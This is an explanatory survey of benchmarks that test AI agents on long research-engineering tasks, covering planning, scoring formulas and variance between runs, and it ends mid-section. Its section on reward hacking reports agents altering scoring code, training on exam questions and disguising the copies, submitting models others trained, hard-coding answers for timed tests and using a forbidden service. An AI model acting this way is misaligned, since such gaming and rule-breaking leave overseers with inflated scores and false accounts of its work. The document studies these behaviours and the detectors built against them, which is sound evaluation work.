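# Evaluating long-horizon planning and open-ended research engineering by AI agents

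## What do these tests ask of an agent, and what is planning?

Benchmarks of open-ended research engineering measure how well an AI agent can improve a program, a model or an experiment over hours or days without human help. Research engineering is the practical work of writing code, running experiments and using measurements to improve systems. The tasks are open-ended because they have no single correct answer and many approaches can produce a good result. People are interested in these benchmarks largely because AI systems may take over parts of AI research.

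One of the smaller tasks comes from *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 36. The agent receives a C program that computes attention, the operation by which a language model weighs each piece of a text against every other piece. The program is correct but takes about 750 milliseconds. The agent has two hours to make it faster on a single processor thread, and it may not store the full table of weights, which for 4,096 pieces of text would have almost 17 million entries. The usual remedy is to work through the table in small blocks. A human-written version, which the agent never sees, takes 100 milliseconds. In its best attempt, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, edited and timed the program 44 times in roughly 40 minutes and reached 18 milliseconds. Grok 4.20, from xAI, ran the timing script once and stopped early.

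This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The slow program is the baseline, and the hidden expert version is the reference solution. The two hours are the budget, which in other tests may also limit computing power or money. The verifier is the program that checks and scores what the agent hands in. Here it times the new code on inputs the agent has not seen, though the agent has a local script for its own measurements. A run is one complete attempt, and Xu and colleagues made three runs for each model on each task.

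An agent is a language model that repeatedly runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. The scaffold, often called a harness, is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, instructions and stopping rules. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) counts the scaffold as part of the agent, whereas *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "agent" only for the model and the prompting that turns its output into actions. Under either definition, a benchmark score reflects both the model and the scaffold.

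### Improving a score, reproducing a result, answering a question

Most of these tests follow the pattern of the attention task. Rank and colleagues give the agent a small base model and ten hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. A base model is a language model that has learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The agent must train it to do well on a specified exam in a subject such as mathematics or programming, starting with no code or training data. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gives agents at least 12 hours for each of its 134 tasks, which range from scientific modelling to computer games. It puts the mean human effort per task at 57 hours. The evaluation organisation METR published an earlier test, RE-Bench, in 2024. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes RE-Bench as seven research-engineering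 problems designed to compare agents with human experts under time limits. MLE-bench, from about the same time, uses 75 competitions from Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website.

In all of these tests, the agent chooses the method and is judged by a numerical score. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *RECLAIM* that a high score cannot establish that an agent is able to carry out a method somebody else prescribed, because any solution that scores well will do. In their own test, agents must reproduce published results. They chose one number in advance from each of 100 papers presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, such as an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. The agent must reach that number, within a tolerance, by running its own experiments. A separate language model then traces every figure the agent reports back to the run that produced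 it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four agents tested, succeeded on 41% of the papers whose authors had released code, data and trained models, but on only 12% of those without released code, where Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did best with 15%. Salunkhe and colleagues did not test the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these percentages are a poor guide to how well the best current systems would do.

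Older reproduction tests differ in how much they give the agent. In CORE-Bench, the agent reruns code that is known to work, and according to Salunkhe and colleagues, recent models have effectively saturated the test. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) is far harder because the agent must reproduce 20 papers from scratch, without the authors' code. A language model grades the attempts against 8,316 separate items.

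*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) also starts from published papers, but it removes the method and keeps the datasets, the weaker baselines and the scoring scripts. The agent has to devise its own method and beat the baselines with it. This requires more invention than speeding up a C program, but the agent still knows from the start which score it has to raise.

Some research questions have no such number. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, to name an unpublished follow-up to one of their own papers and the conditions a good follow-up must meet. One of the 15 tasks is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The agent must work out which experiment would answer that question before it runs anything. It sees the scientists'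 conditions from the start and has no time limit. A language model then checks its paper, code and logs against those conditions. Nine agents produced 135 papers, and none met every condition. Kirgis and colleagues use human judges instead. In what they call shadow evaluations, the researchers behind two unpublished papers graded an agent's attempt at their own paper's research question. Both tests give the agent the question to study.

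The main tests are listed below, starting with those that have a score to improve, followed by the reproduction tests and then the two with open questions.

| Test | What the agent must do | Time limit | Judge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Solve seven research-engineering problems | 8–32 hours | Scoring program | Kirgis and colleagues; Garikaparthi and colleagues |
| MLE-bench | Compete in 75 Kaggle contests | 24 hours | Contest metrics and human leaderboards | Kirgis and colleagues; Garikaparthi and colleagues |
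| AutoLab | Improve 36 slow or weak programs and models | 2–12 hours | Hidden verifier | Xu and colleagues |
| PostTrainBench | Train a small base model for a named exam | 10 hours | Held-out exam; a language model looks for cheating | Rank and colleagues |
| EdgeBench | Improve results on 134 tasks in six families | At least 12 hours | Hidden judge, plus free local tests | *EdgeBench* |
| ResearchGym | Invent a method that beats a paper's baselines | 12–24 hours | The paper's own scoring scripts | Garikaparthi and colleagues |
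| CORE-Bench | Rerun published code and recover its results | 2 hours | Scoring program | Kirgis and colleagues; Garikaparthi and colleagues |
| PaperBench | Rebuild 20 papers without their code | 12 hours | Language model with a rubric | OpenAI; Garikaparthi and colleagues |
| RECLAIM | Recover one number from each of 100 papers | Up to 96 H100-hours per paper | Language model that audits logs | Salunkhe and colleagues |
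| Into the Unknown | Write follow-ups to 15 science papers | None | Language model with scientists' rubrics | Lee and colleagues |
| Shadow evaluations | Answer the questions of two unpublished papers | 6 days | The papers' authors | Kirgis and colleagues |

### What counts as planning

Planning means choosing actions now for their expected later consequences, and revising those choices when the evidence changes. Several other things can produce a good score and are easy to mistake for planning.

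In the attention program example, an agent that changes a line, times the program and keeps the change if it helped is iterating. If it leaves its best version for a while to try an unrelated design, it is exploring. If it keeps working until the two hours are nearly over, it is persistent, and if it avoids a block size that failed an hour ago, it has a working memory of the run. None of this requires it to look ahead. An agent is planning if it spends its first twenty minutes rearranging the data in memory so that it can later add instructions that process eight numbers at once. The rearrangement alone makes the program no faster, and perhaps a little slower, so an agent that kept only changes that helped immediately would discard it.

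In a run that Rank and colleagues print in condensed form, the agent planned ahead in some ways but not in others. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to train Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to write short Python functions. It began by listing seven tasks, checking the clock and measuring the untrained model, which solved none of 20 problems. Then it started training on about 203,000 examples. After 5 hours and 43 minutes, the command timed out with training only 38% complete. Finishing would have needed nine more hours, and the agent had just under four left. It cut the data to 20,000 examples and enlarged the batches, and this time training finished. It then added a missing file, trained once more on 30,000 examples, and ended with a score of 37.3% after 9 hours and 20 minutes.

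The agent reacted sensibly to the timeout, and revising a plan is part of planning. But the first training job needed almost 15 hours and the limit was ten, which the agent could have found out by timing the first few hundred steps. Its list of tasks did not prevent this mistake. A written plan is weak evidence of planning when nobody has checked whether its steps fit the time available.

Chen and colleagues arrange the ways an agent can plan by how early it commits itself. It can write a complete plan and then carry it out. It can also plan one step at a time, looking at each result before planning the next, search among several possible continuations, or use a model of its surroundings to predict what an action would do before taking it. Committing early keeps a long task consistent but breaks down when something unforeseen happens, while committing later copes better with surprises but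 uses more computation. Chen and colleagues think the right choice depends on how uncertain the surroundings are, though they concede that this still lacks a clean test. In one comparison they cite, on well-defined tasks with data tools, making a full plan and replanning when needed was as accurate as step-by-step planning and used between a half and a third of the tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write).

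In research engineering, the time a measurement takes probably matters as much as uncertainty does. Timing the attention program takes less than a second, so trying an idea is often faster than working out whether it will succeed, and an agent with little foresight can do very well. When each trial is a training job of several hours, an agent can run only a few, and a badly chosen one can use up half the available time.

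### Horizon, context and memory

Nearly all of this literature is labeled "long-horizon". Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,547 papers, complain that researchers use the term for three separate things. Horizon, properly, is the number of successive decisions or actions between a task's start and its completion. Context length is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Memory is the whole system's ability to keep information from one step or session available at a later one.

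Task length, context length and long-term memory can vary independently. A scaffold can fit a long task into a short context by summarising earlier work, but the summary may omit a detail that matters later. A system with an enormous context may start every session with no record of previous ones. An assistant that remembers a user's preferences has long-term memory even if it never faces a long task. These differences matter when evaluating planning because memory failures can look like poor planning. If an agent repeats an experiment that failed five hours earlier, it may have planned badly, or its scaffold may have deleted the record, and the final score will be the same in both cases.

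A long time limit also doesn't make a long horizon. The 44 rounds on the attention program took 40 minutes, while the training run of Claude Opus 4.5 took 104 turns over more than nine hours, much of it waiting. (METR's "time horizon" is a different quantity, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate.) The definition itself also has a problem. Chen and colleagues define a task as having a checkable point of completion, but speeding up a program that could always be a little faster has no such point. Such a task allows a long series of dependent decisions but doesn't require one, since a single well-chosen edit may bring most of the gain.

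That edit may also come straight from the model's training. ByteDance's researchers chose day-long tasks for *EdgeBench* partly because they think models usually solve short tasks by recalling what they learned in training, and learn little while doing them. Xu and colleagues place the attention task in the easier of their two tiers, textbook optimisations with well-known techniques, so a fast result there could also depend heavily on recall.

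### Why the difference matters

Many forecasts of explosive AI progress include a stage in which AI systems do AI research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for this stage comes from tasks with a fixed metric to improve, whereas research also involves decisions that no metric guides, such as which hypotheses to test, what evidence would settle the question and when to start over. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to divide research work along similar lines. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, both companies report that their researchers increasingly let agents run experiments but still judge for themselves which results to trust.

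Arguably, though, progress in much of AI research can be measured with a number. Rank and colleagues chose post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant, because standard tests measure progress in it directly, and they credit it with major gains in reasoning, tool use and safety. If enough research is like this, agents that are only good at raising scores quickly could speed it up a great deal without being able to direct a project. Xu and colleagues are more cautious, describing their benchmark as a test of "measurable auto-research" and not of scientific discovery in the broadest sense.

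Benchmarks are a poor guide to how much research involves optimising a single metric, because their builders mostly look for tasks that can be scored. The scientists who worked with Lee and colleagues didn't need scorable tasks, and about half of the 15 follow-ups they proposed had no single metric to optimise. The sample is small and mostly from physics, chemistry and materials science, and the share in AI research may well be different.

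## How is an open-ended task scored, and how can the score mislead?

An open-ended task has no single right answer, so test designers must decide how much credit to give each improvement. Xu and colleagues publish these decisions for all 36 tasks in AutoLab, which makes AutoLab a good example to examine in detail.

In fifteen of the tasks, the agent has to speed up ordinary software, such as a program that sorts 50 million random numbers. Ten are puzzles that depend on a single insight, such as designing a circuit that sorts 16 inputs with as few comparisons as possible. Seven involve developing AI models, and in one of these the agent has 12 hours to train a small language model from scratch. In the other four, the agent has to write fast code for graphics processors in Nvidia's CUDA language. Senior researchers and engineers based the tasks on problems from their own work.

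Each task had at least two expert reviewers who hadn't written it. They checked that only a better solution could raise the score, that the reference solution reached its target within the time limit, that the agent couldn't pass by tampering with the scoring, and that repeated measurements of the same program gave nearly the same result. In the machine-learning tasks, a solution must pass a correctness check before its result counts, and an agent that changes a protected file automatically scores zero. While building the tasks, Xu and colleagues also ran an agent whose only job was to find ways to cheat, and they fixed or dropped any task where it succeeded.

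### Putting different tasks on one scale

Milliseconds and exam marks have no meaningful average, so Xu and colleagues convert every result into a score between 0 and 1. The baseline and the reference solution fix the scale. Where a good solution may be many times better than the baseline, as with running time, the formula is logarithmic:

score = ½ × log(baseline ÷ result) ÷ log(baseline ÷ reference)

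For measures with a naturally limited range, such as accuracy, it is linear:

score = (baseline − result) ÷ (baseline − reference)

These versions apply when a lower result is better. Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. A solution that matches the human-written reference gets 0.5 on the logarithmic scale but 1 on the linear one.

In the attention task, the baseline takes 750 milliseconds and the reference takes 100, so the reference is 7.5 times as fast. A program that takes 60 milliseconds is 12.5 times as fast as the baseline. Its score is half the ratio of the natural logarithms of 12.5 and 7.5 (about 2.53 and 2.01), or 0.63. Claude Opus 4.6's best attempt took 18 milliseconds, almost 42 times as fast as the baseline, and scored about 0.93. The linear column below gives the scores the other formula would have produced.

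| Running time | Speed relative to baseline | Logarithmic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 ms (baseline) | 1× | 0 | 0 |
| 375 ms | 2× | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 100 ms (reference) | 7.5× | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 60 ms | 12.5× | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 18 ms | 41.7× | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 13 ms | 57.7× | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the logarithmic scale, every halving of the running time adds 0.17 to the score, whether it goes from 750 to 375 milliseconds or from 36 to 18. The easy first gains therefore bring few points, and an agent that has beaten the human expert can still improve its score. The linear scale gives more than half its points for the first halving and caps the score at the reference. The cap does no harm for the sorting circuit, because its reference already uses the fewest comparisons known, 60 against the baseline's 80. It is a problem in model development, where an agent that discovered a better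 training method than the expert's would get the same 1.0 as one that only equalled the expert.

Mixing the two formulas also makes the overall average hard to interpret. Twenty-one of the 36 tasks use the logarithmic scale, and an agent that exactly matched the human reference on every task would average only about 0.7. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the models that Xu and colleagues tested, averaged 0.68. It was well ahead of the experts on some tasks and far behind on others, so its average doesn't mean it did 68% as well as they did.

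The reference also affects how hard it is to get full marks. On the logarithmic scale, a score of 1 requires the square of the reference's speedup. In a task about merging sorted tables, the human reference is 2.4 times as fast as the baseline, so a program 5.8 times as fast as the baseline gets full marks. Another task is to compute a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Its baseline is very slow, and the human reference is 10,000 times as fast, so full marks would require a program 100 million times as fast as the baseline. That program would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, less time than a processor needs to read the signal's 32,768 values. None of the 11 main models scored above 0.60 on this task, although ten of them beat the human reference at least once.

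Small changes to the fixed points can matter as much as the choice of formula. The 12-hour training task is scored on perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts unfamiliar text better. Xu and colleagues' description of the task gives a baseline of about 95 and a reference of about 23, but their list of scoring values gives 25 and 18. A model with a perplexity of 23 would score 1.0 with the first pair of numbers and 0.29 with the second. When a task is scored on running time, the fixed points also depend on the hardware, so anyone who repeats the test on a different machine has to measure them again.

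A zero is the least informative score because it can mean that the agent made no improvement, broke a rule, produced wrong output or never submitted anything, or that a server failed. About a quarter of the main models' runs scored zero, and Xu and colleagues read all 302 of them by hand to find out why. Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero in all three of its attempts at the Fourier transform. It probably could have sped the program up, since it did well on other tasks and other models easily passed the reference.

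### Free local tests and a hidden judge

In AutoLab, the agent's only feedback during a run comes from the local script. *EdgeBench* adds feedback from a judge in a separate container. The agent can run tests and simulators in its own workspace as often as it likes, and it can also submit its current work to the judge. The judge scores the work on hidden cases or by private criteria and returns a number, a verdict or a more detailed diagnosis, depending on the task. The agent must wait between submissions and may have to queue, but it can keep working while the judge is running.

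The arrangement imitates ordinary engineering, where developers test their own code all day and learn more slowly from customers or reviewers whether it works. Local tests are quick but may leave out the cases that matter. According to *EdgeBench*, weaker agents more often trusted these tests too much. The system also sends a copy of the agent's work to the judge at fixed intervals, so researchers can follow the agent's progress even when it goes hours without submitting. The agent does not see the resulting scores.

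The limit on submissions can be loose. In one 12-hour run, an agent running GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the published analysis of a gravitational-wave signal and wait two minutes between submissions. It submitted 224 times, and 27 of those submissions raised its best score by at least a tenth of a percentage point. An agent that receives so many scores can learn a good deal about what the judge rewards, even though it never sees the hidden cases. Since *EdgeBench* reports the best score so far from the same judge, some of the improvement may be specific to that judge.

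### Raising the score without doing the work

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the work the score should measure. It is a particular risk in PostTrainBench because the agent has internet access and the exams it trains its model for are public. Rank and colleagues forbid the agent to train on exam questions or answers, change the scoring script, or submit any model it didn't train from the base model provided. In early trials with simpler instructions, one agent altered the scoring code and another downloaded a finished model instead of training its own.

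Clearer rules reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When Rank and colleagues extended the test to more agents, their audit raised 23 flags for exam data in the training material, across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 questions of a graduate science exam, repeated ten times, and stated in a code comment that the purpose was memorisation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 copied exam questions into sets of supposedly synthetic examples, and in one case Opus 4.6 changed superficial details, which disguised the copies. After repeated failures in training, Kimi K2.5 also broke the rule about models by submitting a finished model that somebody else had trained.

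Other cases are less clear. Claude Opus 4.6 used a public collection that happens to include problems derived from one of the exams. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on a file labeled "train" that actually contained the exam. Rank and colleagues define reward hacking broadly enough to include such cases, so their count includes some carelessness. In another run, the same model noted after two and a half hours that it must not use a certain outside service to generate training data. Around the seventh hour, after several failed attempts, it used the service anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the model could still see, which would make the violation partly a memory failure.

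Their remedy is a judge, a second AI agent that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex and reads the code from each run. It decides whether exam data entered the training and whether the agent used a forbidden model, and it must treat unclear data as a violation. A run that fails gets the score of the untrained base model. This removes any gain from cheating that the judge detects, but an agent whose honest attempts have all failed has little to lose by cheating. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may also miss violations or report ones that didn't occur. Its instructions cover only data and models, so it wouldn't catch the use of a forbidden outside service.

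Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs, so Rank and colleagues suspect that more capable agents break the rules more. The evidence is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, close behind Opus 4.6, and had no flags.

A model that doesn't cheat on one benchmark may still cheat on another, though. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, ran seven newer or comparable models three times on each AutoLab task, for 756 runs in all. In a further experiment, each model wrote down lessons from one task and used them on others. Gemini-3.1-Pro learned from its first task that it could imitate a result instead of producing it. Its next task was to speed up SHA-256, a standard calculation that reduces a file to a short fingerprint. The program it submitted returned a stored answer during the timed test instead of computing one. Its best score over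 three runs rose by 0.620, although the calculation was no faster.

One false result of this size can change an experiment's conclusion. Across the 19 tasks in the comparison, the lessons appeared to leave Gemini's best scores almost unchanged, with an average gain of 0.003. Without the false 0.620, the average would have been a loss of about 0.03.

Models also cheated in the main runs. Li and colleagues took each model's best solution to each task, 252 in total, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort them by type. Sixteen (6.3%) exploited a weakness in the evaluation, and three used an approach that was new for the task. The researchers checked every potentially new approach themselves but don't describe checking the exploits, so the count of 16 is less certain. Eight of the 16 came from GPT-5.5, making up more than a fifth of its 36 best solutions, and may have helped it place second in the ranking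 by best scores.

All this happened on a benchmark that had hidden test inputs and correctness checks, and that people had deliberately tried to break. These defences stop the tricks the designers thought of, but the agents' runs sometimes reveal new ones. Xu and colleagues therefore keep reading the runs and repair the verifier when they find a new trick. As a result, a published score can become outdated even when neither the model nor the task has changed.

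### Overfitting to visible feedback

An agent's score can overstate its work even if the agent follows every rule. Suppose it submits 50 equally good programs, and each measured score contains a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring program will look more than two points better than it is, and the agent will keep that one. The score also overstates the work when an agent repeatedly adjusts its method to suit the data on which it gets feedback. Part of the improvement then disappears on new data, a problem known as overfitting.

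Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, measures this directly. It has 29 machine-learning research tasks, and the agent gets 24 hours for each, without internet access. The agent can submit as often as it likes, and each time it receives a score on validation data, which is set aside for feedback. Whenever a submission sets a new validation record, the system also scores it on separate test data but never shows the agent the result. The hidden score therefore always belongs to the program the agent would pick as its best.

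In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 had to make a language model generate text faster on ordinary processors. At one point, its validation score reached a new high while its hidden test score fell. To compare models, Bespoke Labs subtract the hidden test score from the validation score and divide by the larger of the two. An agent that scores 0.50 on validation and 0.40 on the hidden test has a gap of 20%. Bespoke Labs add that a gap doesn't prove overfitting, since the hidden cases may be harder.

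Their scale avoids the upper limit of AutoLab's linear formula. A very simple baseline solution usually gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 0.5, after which the score rises more and more slowly towards 1. For a measure with a best possible value, such as accuracy, the score depends on how far the agent reduces the remaining error. If the baseline is 50% correct and the reference is 75% correct, the reference has halved the error and gets 0.5. An agent that halves the error again, reaching 87.5% correct, gets two thirds, and one that halves it once more gets three quarters.

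The ranking uses the average hidden score over the whole 24 hours, not the final one. Bespoke Labs multiply each hidden score by how long the agent held it, add the results and divide by the total time. They call this the area under the AutoResearch curve. An agent that reaches 0.5 after two hours and never improves gets 0.46. An agent that scores zero for the first 12 hours and then holds 0.7 until the end gets only 0.35, although its final product is better. The measure suits a user who needs a decent result soon. It is less suitable for judging long-term planning, because an agent loses points for every hour it spends on preparation, even if the preparation leads to a better result.

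Scoring the current result or the average over the run so far can change which model ranks first. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had better hidden scores on average for about the first three hours, and Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead after that. But Fable didn't overtake Astra in the running average until about hour 22, and then only narrowly. Bespoke Labs' *Introducing AutoResearchExam* describes Astra as keeping its lead until near the end of the day, which is true only of the running average. At hour 12, Fable would have ranked first by current results and Astra by running average.

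More submissions didn't bring better hidden scores. The correlation between the two across models was −0.26, which is close to nothing with so few models to compare. Bespoke Labs also had a language model classify 200 randomly chosen rounds of work from each agent. GPT-5.6 Sol did nothing except tune the settings of an existing method in 55.5% of its rounds, compared with 27.5% for Astra and 7% for Fable. Constant tuning against one validation score can lead to overfitting, so a lower share is better, but Fable's share leaves out the tuning it did when it sometimes tried several variants on its own data before submitting one.

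A small experiment suggests that the long hours mostly produce insights that can be stated briefly. Bespoke Labs condensed the insights from earlier runs into a single sentence and gave it to an agent limited to 200 turns. On 22 tasks, this raised Claude Opus 5's average hidden score from 0.441 to 0.547, compared with 0.592 after a full run. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 0.403 to 0.447, almost exactly its full-run score of 0.449. The sentence therefore produced about 70% of the full run's extra gain for Opus and nearly all of it for Muse. Finding those insights may take many experiments and good judgement, but a high score after 24 hours doesn't show that the solution itself needed 24 hours of coordinated work.

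### Luck, and the choice between average and best

An agent's score on the same task can vary widely between runs, so most of these benchmarks use several runs and report the average of three (avg@3) or the best of three (best@3). The choice greatly affects the gap between models in Li and colleagues' results, where the strongest and weakest of seven models are 0.237 apart on avg@3 but only 0.122 apart on best@3.

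Scoring agents by their best run out of several can reverse a ranking based on average scores. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 on every run, and another scores 0.9 on a third of its runs and 0.3 on the rest. The first agent has the higher average, 0.6 to 0.5. But the second has about a 70% chance of scoring 0.9 at least once in three runs, so its expected best score out of three (best@3) is 0.72, while the first agent's is still 0.6.

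Real results show the same effect. On the attention task, Xu and colleagues give Gemini 3.1 Pro an average of 0.39 and a best score of 0.69. By the average, its programs are slower than the human reference, and by the best run, they are clearly faster. For the four most erratic models in the test, the best and worst of three runs on a task differed by about 0.3 on average, almost a third of the entire scale. One run of such a model says very little about it. (The overall averages in this part of Xu and colleagues' analysis are higher than in their main results, so the exact spreads deserve some caution.)

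Li and colleagues conclude that current models differ more in reliability than in best performance. They think weaker models can often find a competitive solution but don't find one every time. This is plausible given the results of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the weakest model on average. On the tasks used to test the effect of written lessons, it scored zero in 13 of 57 runs without the lessons and in none with them. The lessons stressed checking the rules and restoring earlier versions.

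The ceiling on the score probably explains part of the narrowing, however. Once several models reach 1.0 on a puzzle, their best@3 scores are the same. On the puzzles, where scores are highest, the gap shrinks from 0.150 on avg@3 to 0.074 on best@3. On the CUDA tasks, where scores are much lower, the gap doesn't shrink: it is 0.403 on avg@3 and 0.414 on best@3. Inconsistency between runs therefore doesn't seem to explain the weaker models' lower scores on those tasks. Best@3 also favours cheating, because one successful trick in three runs is enough to set the score.

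The fewer tasks an average score covers, the more likely it is that a given difference between two models is due to chance. In Xu and colleagues' data, a model's scores on the same task typically vary with a standard deviation of about 0.15. With three runs on each of 36 tasks, chance alone would make the overall averages of two equally good models differ by about 0.02. The gap of 0.237 between Li and colleagues' strongest and weakest models is far too large to be explained this way. But GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, in second to fourth place, are within 0.029 of one another, and a repeat of the experiment could easily change their order. On the four CUDA tasks alone, chance differences of 0.06 would be normal. Claude Opus 4.7 leads on those tasks on average and GPT-5.5 leads on best runs, which may or may not reflect a real difference between them.

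The average is the better guide for most comparisons, and Xu and colleagues recommend using it, or more runs, for erratic models. Best@3 is useful when the user can run an agent three times and pick the best result. For example, someone who wants a faster program can time all three results and keep the quickest. Best@3 is the quality that person can expect, at three times the price of a single run. This works only if checking a result is quick and reliable. If an expert would need days to decide which of three research projects had reached the right conclusion, the user can't simply pick the best one, and the average is closer to what the agent would deliver.

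More runs would settle many of these doubts, but they are expensive. Li and colleagues spent roughly $100,000 running the models for their evaluation, and Claude Opus 4.7 cost an estimated $90 per attempt at a task.

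## Do agents succeed through a good first idea or through repeated trial?

After running 17 models on AutoLab, Xu and colleagues concluded that persistence in testing and editing predicts success better than the quality of the first attempt. If they are right, scores on these benchmarks depend more on persistence and quick feedback than on what a model already knows or can work out in advance.

The comparison covers the flagship models of 11 companies and six older or smaller models, all run in the same scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.68, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.50 and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 0.46. GPT-5.4 (0.36) and Grok 4.20 (0.35) scored below four Chinese models that anyone can download. Larger or newer models didn't always score much higher. DeepSeek's small V4-Flash (0.37) nearly equalled its much larger V4-Pro (0.38), and Qwen 3.6 Plus (0.27) did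 worse than its predecessor (0.37).

Opus 4.6 also took far more steps than most of the others, where a step is one reply from the model, including the commands it issues. Its median run took 57 steps, compared with 12 for Gemini. Xu and colleagues attribute the low ranks of GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 mainly to a tendency to stop too early, not to a lack of ability. But Gemini came second with very short runs, so length can't be the whole explanation.

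### What happened on the attention task

Opus 4.6 kept improving the attention program until it ran in 18 milliseconds. Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 stopped making progress at between 50 and 80 milliseconds, which is still faster than the human reference.

Other models lost time or threw away good work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro spent most of the two hours reasoning between commands, which left them few chances to test anything. DeepSeek ran out of time and ended with a slower program than one it had produced earlier. Qwen 3.6 Plus wrongly decided that one of its versions broke the rules, so it submitted a worse one.

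Grok 4.20 timed its program only once, and Xu and colleagues describe its progress as minimal. But its score of 0.44 corresponds to a running time of about 127 milliseconds, almost six times as fast as the baseline, and its average on this task was the fifth highest of the 11 flagships. Since Grok had hardly any feedback, most of that speedup must have come from knowledge it already had. Opus's program was seven times as fast as Grok's. On this task, a good first idea was enough for a respectable result, and repeated trial probably accounts for much of the gap between that and the best result.

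### Does persistence cause success?

The general claim rests on a comparison across models. Xu and colleagues plot each model's average score against its average number of steps and running time, and the score tends to rise with both. They don't report a correlation coefficient. More importantly, they don't report how good the first attempts were, so their figures can't show whether the quality of the first attempt or the amount of repeated trial better predicts the score. Opus 4.6 has the highest score and an unusually large number of steps, and with so few models, one outlier can account for much of a correlation.

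Even a strong correlation between run length and score would not show that longer runs cause higher scores. A capable model may keep going because most of its edits make the program faster, while a model whose last five edits all failed may reasonably stop. In that case, ability produces both the long run and the high score, and making a weak model work longer would achieve little. The scaffold's instructions also influence when a model stops. When Xu and colleagues tried a scaffold with instructions not to submit early, two weaker models improved considerably but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse.

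Training can also change when a model stops. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares Qwen3.5-27B with a version given further training on agent work. Both had 12 hours to combine several three-dimensional scans of a scene into one. The original model created its own measure of quality, scored highly on it and stopped after 12.1 minutes. The retrained version kept experimenting and re-examined both its measurements and its method. This is a single illustrative case, and the extra training may have improved the model's skill as much as its persistence. The original model relied on a measure that overstated its results, and persistence alone might not have corrected that mistake.

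Persistence can also do harm. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares versions of a model trained on shorter and longer examples of agent work. Training on the longest examples made the model better at tasks that required recovery from errors, but worse at some that a version trained on shorter examples could already solve. On one command-line task, the version trained on shorter examples succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and averaged 13 rounds, while the version trained on the longest succeeded in 3 of 8 and averaged 23. A difference of two successes could easily be chance, but in the failures on another task, the agent often had a working script and broke it while trying to fix a small formatting flaw. Those tasks are pass or fail, whereas in a task like the attention program, an agent can protect itself by keeping its fastest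 version and going back to it.

An agent can't reliably improve through repeated trial when its measurements are poor. In one AutoLab task, the agent chooses up to 5,000 training examples from a pool of 50,000 to make a small language model better at following instructions. Li and colleagues print DeepSeek-V4-Pro's account of its best run. In the second of 15 rounds, the model scored 52% on a 50-question test, compared with 48% before training. With so few questions, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the difference could easily have been chance. DeepSeek nevertheless spent the next six rounds trying to match or beat the 52% score.

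DeepSeek discovered that its training had been making the model worse only when it switched to the full test of 541 questions. Its best solution used eight examples, enough for a single small update, and left the model's score at 47.3%, where it had started. AutoLab's scale for this task runs from 38% to 48%, so that solution earned 0.93. DeepSeek eventually reached this result by persisting, but an agent that had begun with the full test could have reached it in a few rounds.

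Among newer models, Bespoke Labs also found no clear relationship between the number of submissions and the hidden score. Muse Spark 1.3 was the model that most often kept improving in the second half of its 24-hour runs, doing so in about 79% of them, but its final scores were well below those of Claude Opus 5 on the 22 tasks where both figures are available. An agent that starts badly has more room to improve, so late progress isn't in itself a sign of strength.

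### Three measures of the course of a run

Researchers need a score for every stage of a run to see where the gains come from. Li and colleagues, whose study appeared in August 2026, collected these scores for their 756 runs on AutoLab, all of which used Anthropic's Claude Code as the scaffold. Most of the team works at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and technology company whose own model, LongCat-2.0, came sixth of the seven tested.

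Each agent had to keep a journal and save a checkpoint of its work in every round, and the verifier scored the checkpoints. Li and colleagues say they added only record-keeping to the task, but in the full instructions they print, they also tell the agent to use the whole time budget and not to stop after its first improvement. These extra instructions may have raised scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average rose from 0.50 in the earlier study to 0.65 here, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 0.38 to 0.50, though the change of scaffold could also explain the increases.

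Li and colleagues use the checkpoints to calculate three process measures, which describe the course of a run as well as its result. All three follow fixed formulas, so no language model has to judge the agent's reasoning.

Solution framing is meant to show whether an agent chooses good directions. At each checkpoint, the formula takes the best score so far and averages it over three stages:

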